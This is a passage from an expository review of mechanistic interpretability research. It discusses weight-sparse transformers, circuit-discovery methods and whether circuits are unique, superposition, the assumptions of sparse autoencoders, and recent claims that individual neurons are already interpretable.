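Defenders of short explanations can reply that an explanation need not cover everything, provided it states how much it covers. A hypothetical example from an online discussion involves a model with 100 billion parameters and an average prediction error of 2 nats per token (a nat is about 1.44 bits). A 300-kilobyte manual that a person can understand explains how the model could reach an error of 2.5 nats. At 3.6 bits per parameter, the model's capacity is 45 gigabytes, or 150,000 times the size of the manual.

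Such a manual would be a great achievement, and a high memorisation capacity doesn't rule it out. But the share of the performance it explains depends on the starting point. Guessing at random among 50,000 tokens gives an error of about 10.8 nats. The model reduces this by 8.8 nats, and the manual explains 8.3 of them, or 94 per cent. If we start from a simple table of word pairs with an error of, say, 4 nats, the manual explains 1.5 of 2 nats, or 75 per cent. Earlier, Bushnaq and colleagues avoided choosing a starting point by asking how much training the original model needed to reach the same error.

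An average error can also hide the behaviour that matters most. If the manual misses a behaviour that affects one token in a million, and its prediction there is worse than the model's by 10 nats, the average error rises by only 0.00001 nats. The average error of a partial explanation therefore measures its accuracy on ordinary text, but reveals almost nothing about its accuracy on rare or unfamiliar inputs, where Friedman's simplified models failed.

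### Training networks to be simple

Engineers could also train networks to be easier to explain. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) did this at OpenAI in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* by forcing most of a network's weights to be zero. After each training step, they kept the largest weights in each weight matrix and set the rest to zero, keeping fewer as training went on. In their sparsest models, only about 1 weight in 1,000 is nonzero, so each neuron connects to few others.

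The models learned to predict Python code, and the researchers tested them on 20 simple tasks, such as choosing whether to close a piece of text with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit that kept the error below a fixed limit when they froze the rest of the model at its average activation. These circuits had about one-sixteenth as many connections as the circuits in ordinary, dense models that predicted Python code about equally well overall.

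The quotation-mark circuit has only nine connections. One neuron detects a quotation mark, another records whether it is single or double, and an attention head copies this record to the end of the text.

Another circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. It averages a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text and treats a high average as a sign that the list is nested inside another. Gao and colleagues realised that a long list would dilute the average, so the model should wrongly close a long nested list with one bracket. The full model did make this mistake, and so did dense models of similar ability. The short explanation thus predicted a failure on unusual inputs. But the explanation took about a day of work, and the researchers had picked this circuit and two others for close study because they looked simple.

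For a model of a given size, setting more weights to zero makes the circuits smaller but the predictions worse. A larger model can make up for this, but sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense ones of similar ability, both to train and to run. Gao and colleagues had difficulty keeping circuits simple in models with more than tens of millions of non-zero weights, and they doubt that sparse models will ever be as efficient as dense ones. They also acknowledge that more capable models may do complex tasks in ways that "fundamentally defy simple description".

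A sparse network may still need a long description as a whole. If 1 weight in 1,000 is non-zero, recording the position of each non-zero weight takes about 11 bits. For 10 million such weights, the positions alone take about 14 megabytes. The circuits are short because each task uses a tiny part of the network. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) acknowledges that large parts of the models' computation remain uninterpreted.

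Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, tried to measure how much of a sparse network has a short explanation. They set one weight at a time to zero and recorded where the network's predictions changed most. A language model then wrote up to 100 short rules for where the weight matters. A rule passed if restoring the weight only where the rule applied recovered at least 75 per cent of the loss in performance, and restoring it everywhere else recovered at most 25 per cent. They then retested the best rule for each weight on ten new samples of text.

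| Model | Weights with a passing rule on the original text | Weights with a rule that passed reliably on new text |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse, Python code | 37.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse, short stories | 21.4% | 9.6% |
| Dense, short stories | 13.2% | 1.5% |
| Dense, general text (Pythia) | 12.0% | 0.4% |

These figures exclude the weights that are zero. Sparse training clearly helps, but even in the better of the two sparse models, 85 per cent of the nonzero weights have no reliable rule. A rule that passes describes only when a weight matters, not what it contributes. Without the retest, someone might have concluded that an eighth of the weights in a dense model were understandable.

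Dense networks may be easier to describe in other units. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, by Arora, Wu and colleagues, reports that ordinary neurons give as sparse a description as sparse autoencoders do. Gao and colleagues also trained a sparse model alongside a dense one, with linear maps to translate between their activations. When they changed the sparse model's record of the quotation mark and translated the change into the dense model's activations, the dense model became much more likely to output the other mark. A second edit of this kind had a weaker effect. Gao and colleagues call these results preliminary.

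### Small circuits that the full model does not use

Friedman and colleagues left large language models to future work. Drori (2026), in *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, ran a closely parallel study that also used small models but tested the sparse circuits themselves. Drori trained sparse models on short stories and extracted circuits much as Gao and colleagues had. On two of three tasks, the circuits were again smaller than a dense model's and looked interpretable. On the third, this was true of only some of the sparse models, and the difference was smaller.

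Drori then searched for a circuit that performs a nonsense task, outputting "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. The search found a circuit of about 30 parts that was right more than 95 per cent of the time. The sensible version of the task, choosing "he" or "she", needed about 10 parts. The model had no reason to learn the nonsense task, so the search must have assembled the ability by choosing which parts to remove. Success on this task, like success on a null network, means that a small, accurate circuit is weak evidence of a mechanism in the full model.

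In another task, the model is given a sentence such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged" and should continue it with "him". Drori searched for circuits using only sentences that contained one man and one woman. A circuit can get these right by matching the pronoun to the first name, or by using the second name and choosing the opposite pronoun. The two methods give different answers when both people are men or both are women. On such sentences, the full model gave the right pronoun an average probability of 81 per cent, so it was not relying on the second method. But many of the 77 circuits that met the accuracy limit gave the right pronoun a probability near zero.

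Like Friedman's simplified networks, the circuits matched the model on familiar sentences but failed on new ones. Drori attributes this failure to the method of extracting circuits rather than to sparse training. His searches set the removed parts to zero, which gave smaller circuits than freezing those parts at their averages, but he suspects that using averages would have been more faithful. With averages, the circuit for choosing a pronoun had about 100 parts. He suggests finding a search method that keeps circuits faithful to the full model, then checking whether sparse models still have smaller circuits than dense ones.

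## Does the evidence single out one circuit?

Even if a circuit matches the full model on both familiar and new inputs, calling it "the circuit" for a task still assumes that a few of the network's components are enough to produce the behaviour, and that the smallest set that works is the real mechanism. If several quite different sets work equally well, the second assumption is doubtful even if the first is true.

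### How researchers search for a circuit

Researchers first draw the network as a graph. In a transformer, the nodes are usually attention heads and MLP blocks (layers of ordinary neurons), and an edge joins two nodes if the output of one can feed into the other. GPT-2 small has 144 heads and 12 MLP blocks, but Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, counts 32,491 edges. There are so many because nodes can receive input from all earlier layers and each head has three separate inputs.

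Conmy and colleagues introduced a common search method, automatic circuit discovery (ACDC), in 2023. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues applied it to a copying task in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026). The model reads five words, a target word, ten other words and then the first five again, and should predict the target.

1. The researchers pair each sequence with a corrupted version, in which random words replace the five repeated ones. Nothing in the corrupted version indicates which word to copy.
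2. They take one edge and replace the activation it carries with its value from the corrupted version.
3. They measure how far the predictions are now from the full model's, using KL divergence.
4. If the divergence is below a fixed threshold, they remove the edge for good. Otherwise they keep it.
5. They repeat this for the other edges, leaving the removed ones corrupted.

A higher threshold gives a smaller and less accurate circuit. Some other methods use gradients to estimate the effect of every edge at once. Others train an on/off switch for each edge, with a penalty for every edge left on.

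Bayat Makou and colleagues use four standard measures to judge the result, where C is the set of edges in the circuit and E is the set of all edges:

- Faithfulness is the average KL divergence between the circuit's predictions and the full model's.
- Sufficiency is the circuit's accuracy when all the other edges carry corrupted values.
- Necessity is how far accuracy falls when the circuit's edges are corrupted and the others are not. Some researchers call this completeness.
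- Minimality is |C|/|E|, the circuit's share of all the edges.

The minimality measure gives only the circuit's size. If a circuit has 3 per cent of the edges, one with 2 per cent might still have been enough.

By these measures, results on the copying task support the first assumption. Bayat Makou and colleagues extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. In the largest model, the circuits kept an average of 2.8 per cent of the 80,581 edges and were about 88 per cent accurate. Corrupting a circuit's edges reduced accuracy to zero in 69 of the 75 cases, and to at most 1 in 225 in the other six. But 2.8 per cent is still about 2,300 edges, far too many to examine one by one.

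Sufficiency scores also depend on which edges researchers leave active. Many studies keep all the outgoing edges of any component that has at least one edge in the circuit. In the largest Pythia model, this more lenient test raised the accuracy of the edges common to all conditions by 85 percentage points.

### Counting the explanations of a small network

Méloux and colleagues studied networks so small that they could list every candidate circuit. Their main example has two hidden layers of three neurons each and computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1.

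The researchers tried two ways of explaining the network. They first looked for circuits and then interpreted them. They found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly with the rest of the network removed. The neurons in each circuit could be labelled as logic gates in about 536 ways on average, giving 45,543 explanations in total. The second method started with two candidate algorithms and searched for neurons that might hold their intermediate results. Both algorithms fitted, and 159 ways of mapping them onto the network gave an interchange-intervention accuracy of 100 per cent.

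A second XOR network, for which the paper lists all of one circuit's labels, helps to explain these numbers. One hidden neuron's activation is lowest when both inputs are 1, higher when only one input is 1, and highest when both are 0. To treat the neuron as a logic gate, we must choose a threshold above which its activation counts as 1. The neuron computes "not both" if the threshold is between the lowest and middle activations, and "neither" if it is between the middle and highest.

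Some of the 45,543 explanations differ only in a case that no ordinary input produces. Suppose we read one neuron as "not both" and another as "neither". No input makes "neither" true and "not both" false, but two explanations may differ only in which gate they assign to a neuron in the next layer, where the two gates disagree only in that case. A patch could create the case by copying the first neuron's activation from a run with both inputs at 1 into a run with both at 0, and might then rule out one of those gates. The count is therefore partly due to a weak test, which uses only ordinary inputs. This objection doesn't apply to the 159 placements, which had already passed tests with swapped activations.

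When Méloux and colleagues increased the size of each hidden layer from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit explanations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect placements rose from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one circuit explanation. Training a network to compute several logic gates at once reduced the number, but adding gates beyond four did not reduce it further. In a larger network that tells handwritten 0s from 1s, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

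Preferring the sparsest circuit still left more than one explanation in these experiments. Méloux and colleagues also ask whether an explanation should be rejected in favor of an entirely different one just because its circuit has one more neuron.

### Nearly separate circuits in GPT-2

In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) found a similar problem in GPT-2 on indirect object identification, the task of choosing between two names. They trained an on/off switch for each edge so that the chosen edges could do the task with all the others set to zero. Then they searched again, with a penalty for reusing edges from the first circuit.

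The search found two circuits, with 1,158 and 1,289 edges, that each chose the right name every time. They share 96 edges, or 4.1 per cent of the 2,351 edges that appear in either. Two random sets of these sizes would share about 46. Repeating the search produced 20 good circuits, and the number of edges common to all of them fell as more were found. One circuit had only three edges, and when the researchers removed any one of them from the network, they could still find other good circuits.

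However, A and B may not be independent mechanisms. When Chen and colleagues removed A and kept everything else, accuracy fell to 46.2 per cent, about the same as guessing between two names. The remaining network still contained 1,193 of B's 1,289 edges, and B alone has perfect accuracy. So B does not compensate for the loss of A, either because it depends heavily on the 96 edges they share or because other parts of the network interfere with it.

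Chen and colleagues argue that both circuits matter when the model runs normally, since removing either one ruins performance. But their search favors circuits whose removal does damage, so this result partly reflects how they chose the circuits. The search may also have assembled the ability itself, as happened in Drori's nonsense task. The experiment shows that a perfect score does not single out one circuit, but it is less clear that GPT-2 itself does the task in 20 ways.

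### Different circuits with the same accuracy

Bayat Makou and colleagues asked whether circuits that look different also behave differently. They ran the copying task with words from four frequency bands and with a mixture of all four. For each of the five conditions, they drew three separate samples and extracted a circuit from each.

In the largest model, two circuits from the same band overlapped by 38.5 per cent on average, and two from different bands by 36.6 per cent. Drawing a new sample of words from the same band therefore changed the circuit almost as much as switching to another band.

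These differences had little effect on accuracy. When the researchers tested circuits on another sample from the same band, average accuracy was between 99.0 and 101.7 per cent of its original level, depending on the model. They also took the edges common to all five conditions and added those found in only one band. In the largest model, this raised accuracy on that band by 75.6 percentage points and on the others by 73.3. If the added edges performed a special computation for rare words, for example, they should have helped much less with common words. In the four larger models, the edges found in at least three of the five conditions recovered at least 99 per cent of the accuracy lost by keeping only the edges common to all five.

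A finding of no difference is informative only if the method could have detected one. To check this, the researchers trained small transformers to follow one of two rules, depending on the first token of the prompt. One rule was to copy a token from the prompt, and the other was to ignore the prompt and answer from a memorised table. In six of these models, removing attention heads damaged only the copying and removing MLP blocks damaged only the memorised answers, so the two rules used different components. Circuits for the same rule overlapped by 79 per cent, and circuits for different rules overlapped by 21 per cent. Edges specific to one rule did not help with the other.

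The circuits for copying are not perfectly interchangeable. In the largest model, circuits from the two rarer bands scored 92.1 per cent on the more common words, but circuits from the more common words scored only 71.7 per cent on the rarer ones. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this difference to the rare-word circuits having more edges. Their results best fit one mechanism with a stable core and many optional connections, with each search keeping a different selection of those connections. Chen and colleagues, by contrast, found nearly separate circuits.

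### Do the circuits make the same mistakes?

Mahale reached the opposite conclusion about interchangeability. He searched for indirect object identification circuits in GPT-2 small, using 15,840 combinations of settings from published software. The settings included the search objective, the method of corrupting edges and the score that determines the circuit's size. Only 7,561 combinations produced a circuit, and half of all pairs of these circuits overlapped by 4 per cent or less.

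He then used a fixed rule to turn each circuit into a statement of the kind the European Union's AI Act might require in a system's technical documentation. About 48 per cent of the statements attributed the behaviour to early layers and 44 per cent to late layers. An auditor's settings could therefore determine which part of the model the documentation describes. When Mahale compared only circuits of the same size, the statements still named different layers in 27 per cent of pairs, compared with 38 per cent for random circuits.

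To see whether the circuits were functionally alike, he checked how often two of them were both right or both wrong on the same example. They agreed 60.3 per cent of the time. Two circuits can agree by coincidence, however, so he also calculated Cohen's kappa,

κ = (p − q) / (1 − q),

where p is the observed agreement and q is the agreement we would expect if the circuits' mistakes were unrelated. Here q is about 59.7 per cent, so κ is only 0.015. A value of 1 would mean perfect agreement. Mahale concludes that his circuits are not interchangeable and presents this as an answer to Bayat Makou and colleagues.

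Much of the disagreement comes from which circuits each study includes. In the four larger Pythia models, every circuit kept at least 80 per cent of the model's accuracy on the words used to find it. A third of Mahale's circuits have only ten edges, and his smallest circuits are about 51 per cent accurate. If the choice is between two names, that is close to chance, and we should not expect the answers of these circuits to agree more often than by chance. They may have been included because over half of his circuits come from settings that scored circuits by comprehensiveness, which usually means the damage done by removing a circuit.

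The two studies also measure equivalence differently. Mahale's largest circuits are right about 95 per cent of the time and agree on about 92 per cent of examples, but even their κ, which corrects for chance agreement, stays below 0.05. Bayat Makou and colleagues report agreement of 78 to 93 per cent for the four larger models and count it as evidence that the circuits behave alike. But circuits with average accuracies like theirs, between about 86 and 96 per cent, would agree on roughly 76 to 92 per cent of examples even if their mistakes were unrelated. Both studies therefore found that two different accurate circuits usually both get the right answer, but neither study's raw agreement figures show that the circuits fail on the same examples.

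The better evidence for a single copying mechanism comes from an experiment on the full model rather than the circuits. Bayat Makou and colleagues copied activations from one run to another at the position where the model makes its prediction. In the four larger models, the output followed the copied activation at least 94 per cent of the time, and using words from different bands in the two runs made almost no difference.

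The method of corrupting edges probably matters too. In Mahale's data, the combination of ablation method and corrupted input accounts for 79 per cent of the variation in circuit size. Bayat Makou and colleagues used corrupted versions of the input in their main tests. When they set the missing edges to zero instead, accuracy in the three largest models fell to near chance, too low for a comparison. The studies also used different tasks and models, and nobody has yet run both designs on the same ones. A direct test would be to take Mahale's circuits, keep only those with high accuracy under one ablation method, and recalculate κ.

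### Comparing the internal steps

Accuracy and shared mistakes both measure outputs. Two circuits could produce identical outputs by different steps, so some researchers compare activations instead. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) proposes a test of whether two models use the same algorithm, which works even if nobody knows the algorithm.

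One method compares two models using variants of each, made by altering components outside the model's circuit, which should leave its algorithm unchanged. It then tests whether a model's activations are more similar to those of its own variant than to those of the other model. The score is near 1 if either is equally likely to be more similar, and near 0 if the variant always is.

The first test used 600 transformers built to check whether ten numbers include each of 1 to 10 exactly once. Some models sort the numbers and others look for duplicates. The average score between these two groups was 0.01, compared with 0.43 among the four sorting algorithms. On indirect object identification, scores averaged 0.73 within the GPT-2 family, 0.92 within the Pythia family, and 0.13 between the two. This agrees with earlier studies that found different circuits in the two families.

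A test like this could help settle whether different circuits in one model carry out the same steps. But Sun and Toneva need to know which components lie outside the circuit before making the variants, so if many circuits fit equally well, the choice of circuit may affect the result.

### Every subset of twelve neurons

Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, avoided incomplete searches by studying groups of only 12 neurons, which have 2^12 = 4,096 subsets. He used two-step questions such as "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?", where the intermediate step is Simba and the answer is Scar. For each question, he chose 12 neurons and replaced their activations with those from the simpler question "Who is the main character of The Lion King?"

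In three models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters, this made the model prefer the intermediate step to the answer in 28 of 32 cases. Doing the same to twelve random neurons never had this effect. The whole group was rarely necessary. On the Lion King question, the smallest subset that changed the preference had four neurons in one model, seven in another and eight in the third. In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change the preference.

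Such alternatives were more common when the model's confidence was low. Yavuz measured confidence by the margin between the model's scores for the answer and for the intermediate step. Separate subsets existed in 13 of the 15 cases with a margin below 4, but in 4 of the 13 with a higher margin. He chose the cut-off after seeing some of the results and calls the finding exploratory.

Adding up equal effects would produce much the same pattern. Suppose each of the 12 neurons reduces the margin by 1. If the margin is 4.5, any five neurons are enough, and two groups of five can have no neuron in common. If the margin is 7.5, we need eight neurons, and any two groups of eight must share at least four. The neurons do the same thing in both cases, but only the second seems to have an indispensable core. In Yavuz's data, the neurons' effects were fairly close to additive, so whether a circuit looks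 unique can depend on how large a change we require.

An earlier experiment in the same paper shows that the result can depend heavily on the ablation method. In a model with 600 million parameters, setting 12 selected neurons to zero reduced the margin on questions about capital cities by 27 per cent. Replacing their activations with values from other capital questions had almost no effect. Each neuron had nearly the same activation for every question, so the margin depended on the neurons being active, but there was no sign that they carried information about any particular city. Someone who tested the neurons only by setting them to zero might have included all 12 in a circuit for recalling that Paris is the capital of France.

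### Statistical tests for circuits

Researchers can check some of these claims with a formal hypothesis test, which calculates how unlikely the results would be if the claim were false. For example, Bayat Makou and colleagues compared each circuit with 100 random sets of the same number of edges, and every circuit beat all 100. A circuit that was no better than a random set would do this less than 1 per cent of the time.

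This is an easy test to pass, because most random sets of edges do nothing useful. Shi and colleagues developed stricter tests in 2024. Bayat Makou and colleagues cite that work and another study as showing that many published circuits fail strict tests of both sufficiency and necessity.

Researchers can test interchangeability too. In a second task, the Pythia models had to choose "is" or "are" to agree with a noun. Bayat Makou and colleagues measured how much better circuits did on their own frequency band than on two others. They then shuffled the band labels within each of three samples. Three labels have six possible orders, so three samples allow 6³ = 216 arrangements. In the model with 410 million parameters, the true labels gave a bigger advantage than any other arrangement, which would happen by chance about once in 216. But the advantage was only 1.9 percentage points, and in the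 other four models it was not statistically significant.

A non-significant result does not prove that circuits are equivalent, since a small experiment can easily miss a real difference. On the copying task, the researchers estimate that they had an 80 per cent chance of detecting an advantage of 1.3 to 2.6 points, depending on the model. Their results therefore count only against differences larger than that. The claim that the circuits are interchangeable becomes testable once someone specifies how large a difference would refute it.

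### Why researchers seldom check for the smallest circuit

Showing that a circuit is the smallest one that works is much harder, because it means ruling out every smaller set of edges. GPT-2 small has 2^32,491 sets of edges, a number with 9,781 digits. Some searches can succeed without trying every candidate, as when a satnav finds the shortest route. But Adolfi and colleagues found that the search for minimal circuits is intractable in general, which means that no practical method is likely to solve every case in a reasonable time, though particular networks may still be easy.

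Methods like ACDC therefore take the shortcut of testing edges one at a time. Suppose a network can do a task by either of two routes, one that uses only edge P and one that needs edges Q, R and S together. If the search tests P first, it removes P because the other route still works. Q, R and S are then all essential, so the search stops with a circuit of three edges, even though the smallest circuit is P alone. If it had tested Q, R or S first, it would have found P.

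Even showing that a circuit has no unnecessary parts takes more than removing them one at a time. Two components might cancel each other's effects, so that removing either one does damage but removing both does none. Yavuz at first tested his subsets by removing single neurons, but later required that no smaller subset of a set work. He could check this because he had measured all 4,096 subsets of the 12 neurons he picked. His sets are minimal only among those 12.

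When researchers call a circuit minimal, they usually mean that it is the smallest one their search found. Choosing that circuit is a reasonable working rule because smaller circuits are easier to understand and test. The rule would become a claim about the network if someone predicted that, among circuits that fit the original data equally well, smaller ones match the full model better on held-out interventions. An experiment could disprove that prediction, but finding a smaller circuit that also works shows only that the previous one was not the smallest.

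## Do internal units have single, simple meanings?

After finding a circuit, a researcher still has to work out what each component does. This is easiest if each component has a single meaning that can be described briefly. Neurons often seem to have several meanings, so since about 2023 many researchers have instead studied units from a second, specially trained model. In late 2026, some argued that the second model is largely unnecessary because most neurons can be interpreted directly.

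### Polysemantic neurons and superposition

The best-known polysemantic neuron is in InceptionV1, an image-recognition network that Google released in 2014. It responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. If a circuit includes this neuron, we can't tell from the neuron's activation alone whether the circuit is processing an animal or a vehicle.

The leading explanation for such neurons has been superposition, the storage of more features than there are neurons, by giving features overlapping directions. Suppose a layer has two neurons, whose activations can be positive or negative, and the network has to record three features, A, B and C. Only two directions at right angles fit into a plane, but there is room for three at 120 degrees to each other:

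A = (1, 0), B = (−0.5, 0.87), C = (−0.5, −0.87).

A later neuron measures a feature's strength by projecting the activations onto that feature's direction and replacing a negative result with zero. If only A is present, at strength 1, the projections are 1 for A and −0.5 for B and C, so the later neurons output 1, 0 and 0, which is correct. If A and B are both present at strength 1, the activations add up to (0.5, 0.87), and the later neurons output only 0.5 for each of them.

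The network can tolerate such errors if they are rare. If each feature is present in 1 per cent of inputs, independently of the others, two or more occur together in only about 3 inputs in 10,000. But neither neuron has a single meaning. The second, for example, is positive for B and negative for C.

Whether a network needs superposition depends on how many neurons it has relative to the number of features it records. *Complete or Sparse* (2026) proves, for an idealised model of sparse data, that the best code gives each neuron one readable meaning if there are enough neurons and activations cannot be negative. With too few neurons, the best code spreads features across several neurons, but a method like a sparse autoencoder can still recover them. Nobody knows how many features a real language model records, so the theorem doesn't show which case applies to one.

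### What a sparse autoencoder assumes

A sparse autoencoder is meant to recover the overlapping directions. It describes a list of activations x as

x̂ = b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ,

where b is a fixed starting point, each d is a direction from the learned dictionary, and each z is the strength of that entry, which is zero or positive. The dictionary usually has many more entries than the layer has neurons. Training adjusts the autoencoder to make

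‖x − x̂‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + zₘ)

as small as possible on average over many tokens. The squared distance is the reconstruction error, and the rest is a sparsity penalty, with λ determining how much it counts. Some versions have no penalty and simply allow a fixed number of active entries per token.

The penalty makes the autoencoder underestimate the strengths of features. Suppose a feature has a true strength of s, and its direction has length 1 and is at right angles to those of the other active features. The best strength z for the autoencoder to assign is the one that minimises (s − z)² + λz, which is s − λ/2, or zero if that is negative. With λ = 0.4, a feature of strength 1 is assigned 0.8, and a feature of strength 0.15 is assigned zero, even if the network uses it.

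Adding up entries is appropriate only if features are linear, meaning that each entry contributes the same direction whatever else is present and only its strength varies. A feature that follows a curve, such as the days of the week arranged in a circle, needs several entries. In *Feature Integration Spaces*, Claflin disputes the linearity assumption for another reason, proposing that networks record both features and the ways they combine in the same activations.

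The penalty also assumes that features are sparse. If hundreds of features each contributed a little to every token, the autoencoder would still produce a short list of active entries, and the rest would appear only as error. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) traces the idea to work by Olshausen and Field in the 1990s, who described natural signals as sparse combinations of a large set of basic patterns. The paper contrasts this approach with independent component analysis, a related method that explicitly requires the components to be statistically independent.

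The autoencoder's objective also treats tokens as independent of one another. It averages a separate score for each token, so shuffling the tokens would not change it. In Bayesian terms, the penalty amounts to a prior under which an entry's strength at one token is independent of its strength at any other. But if a feature for "this text is in French" is active on one token, it will almost certainly be active on the next, yet it gets the same penalty as a feature that appears equally often at random.

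Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Priors in Time*, found that activations in language models violate this assumption, because activations at different positions in a text are related and vary along more dimensions as the text goes on. They propose a method that splits each activation into a part that can be predicted from earlier tokens and a part that is new.

The rule for when an entry is active also builds in an assumption about the shape of concepts, as Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025) explain in *Projecting Assumptions*. In a standard autoencoder, an entry is active everywhere on one side of a flat boundary in activation space. If a network arranges cold, warm and hot along a line, no single entry can be active only for warm. Other designs allow other shapes, so each design can miss concepts that another would find. Hindupur and colleagues conclude that no one design is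 best for every kind of concept.

### Readable features in networks that have learned nothing

In 2009, neuroscientists reported putting a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showing it photographs of people. They found what looked like brain activity because they made thousands of comparisons without correcting for chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux et al., 2025) uses this example to argue that interpretability has a similar problem. Several interpretability methods, including sparse autoencoders, can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights. The paper recommends treating an explanation as a statistical hypothesis and testing it against alternatives such as a random network.

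Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) ran this test in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*. They trained autoencoders on Pythia models of many sizes and on copies with random weights. A language model then described each entry from examples of text that activated it, and they measured how well the description predicted the entry's activity on other text. In many settings, the descriptions predicted activity about as well for the random networks as for the trained ones.

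This is less strange than it sounds. Suppose the input to a layer is a sparse sum, x = s₁d₁ + s₂d₂ + …, in which most of the strengths are zero. Multiplying by a table of random weights W gives

Wx = s₁(Wd₁) + s₂(Wd₂) + … .

The directions have changed but the strengths have not, so the result is exactly as sparse as the input. A random layer can therefore pass on a sparse code that was already in the text. If an entry in a random network is active on the word "Paris", the link to that word is real, because the activations depend on the input word, but it is evidence about the text rather than about anything the network has learned.

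Defenders of autoencoders can reply that trained networks also contain abstract features, which depend on more than the current word, and that an average score hides this difference. Heap and colleagues recommend measuring how abstract features are and comparing trained networks to random ones. With this reply, defenders can still claim that some autoencoder features reflect learning, but they can't use a high average readability score as evidence for it.

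### Repeat runs and larger dictionaries

If an autoencoder finds the network's own units, training it again from a different random starting point should find the same ones. Paulo and Belrose (2025) tested this in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*. When they trained an autoencoder with about 131,000 entries on one layer of the language model Llama 3 8B, only about 30 per cent of the features were shared across runs. Autoencoders with a sparsity penalty were more consistent than those that fix the number of active entries. Paulo and Belrose conclude that the features are a useful way of dividing up activations rather than a complete list of the features the model uses.

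A low overlap might only mean that the model has more features than fit into one dictionary. Suppose each run picks 131,000 features at random from a larger pool of real ones. Two runs will share 30 per cent of their features if the pool contains about 437,000. We could test this with a third run. If this explanation is right, 51 per cent of the third run's features should appear in at least one of the first two. If instead every run finds the same stable core and the rest of its features are unique to that run, the figure should stay near 30 per cent.

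*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) gives some support to the idea of a stable core. It found that many features of transcoders, the sparse replacements for a layer's computation, closely match individual neurons in both direction and activations. The remaining features vary between training runs and do not match the layer's slopes, meaning how its outputs respond to small changes in its inputs. Yet they represent many further concepts that people can interpret. A feature can therefore be readable without being a stable part of the network's computation, and an automated readability score does not test for that stability.

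Changing the size of the dictionary changes the features too. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) moved entries from larger autoencoders into smaller ones. Some could replace similar entries already there. Others improved the smaller autoencoder's reconstruction by adding features it had missed. The researchers also trained a second autoencoder on the dictionary of the first, and found that large dictionaries include entries that are combinations of others. An entry for Einstein, for example, broke down into "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person".

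The sparsity penalty helps explain these combinations. Suppose an input is red and triangular, and the network represents the two properties as directions at right angles, each with a strength of 1. Separate entries for "red" and "triangle" give a penalty of 2λ. A single entry for "red triangle" points halfway between them and needs a strength of √2, so its penalty is about 1.41λ. Both options reconstruct the activations perfectly. If the dictionary has room, training will therefore tend to add an entry for the combination, although the network in this example has no such unit.

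The right level of detail arguably depends on the purpose. Someone investigating how a model handles physics questions, for example, may want a dictionary entry for Einstein. Ayonrinde and colleagues propose using description length to choose the dictionary size. But if researchers choose the level of detail for their own convenience, the resulting units are part of a working rule, and finding them is not evidence that the network is built from them.

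### The cat-and-car neuron, reread

These problems have led some researchers back to neurons, which don't depend on a second model's starting point or dictionary size. Arora and colleagues had already found that neurons give as sparse a description as autoencoder features. The argument for using neurons became widely known on 15 October 2026, when Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the AI company Goodfire, published the essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. Cammarata had co-written the 2020 paper that presented the cat-and-car neuron as an example of unrelated meanings, and he now thinks he and his colleagues misread that neuron.

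According to Cammarata, the neuron detects a V shape, which appears in both a cat's pointed face and the front of a car seen at an angle. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* reports that the neuron also responds to fox faces and V-shaped flames, while rounded shapes have the opposite effect. Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* includes the corner of a pool table and the nose of a bullet train among its examples. A 30 October revision of the essay clarified that the neuron still detects cats and cars, and that the V shape is the feature they share.

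The new description, "V shape", is better because it covers cases that "cats and cars" does not. It would be more convincing if someone had used it to predict the neuron's response to pictures not yet examined, since an ingenious observer can usually find something that any two objects have in common. It is also somewhat uncertain whether a V shape alone accounts for the response. If a cat's face activates the neuron much more than a plain V of the same size and angle, then "V shape" is only part of the description.

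Cammarata calls the general pattern recursive generalization. During training, a neuron starts responding to things related to what it already detects, and then to things related to those. One neuron in a language model first detected "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". On this account, neurons group things that the network treats as similar, whereas superposition would group unrelated things because they seldom occur together.

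He also has evidence from retraining. In the original studies, almost none of the neurons in InceptionV1's last layer were easy to interpret. He reports that 99 to 100 per cent were easy to interpret after retraining with ordinary improvements to the architecture and the same size and training data. He trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes and found that neurons in smaller ones represented coarser concepts, such as cars in general, instead of mixtures of unrelated things.

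This seems to conflict with the prediction that networks with too few neurons spread their features out. Both can be true if a small network stops distinguishing between kinds of car and so has fewer features to record. An image classifier may still work well enough without such distinctions, but a language model that must keep many facts separate can drop fewer of them, so results from InceptionV1 may not apply to language models.

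### How many neurons have one main meaning?

Cammarata estimated the share of neurons with one main meaning in two language models. One is GPT-2 XL, an early OpenAI model with 307,200 neurons. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that he found one main meaning for about 70 per cent of a random sample of 500 neurons. If his labels are right, the sampling error is about 4 percentage points either way.

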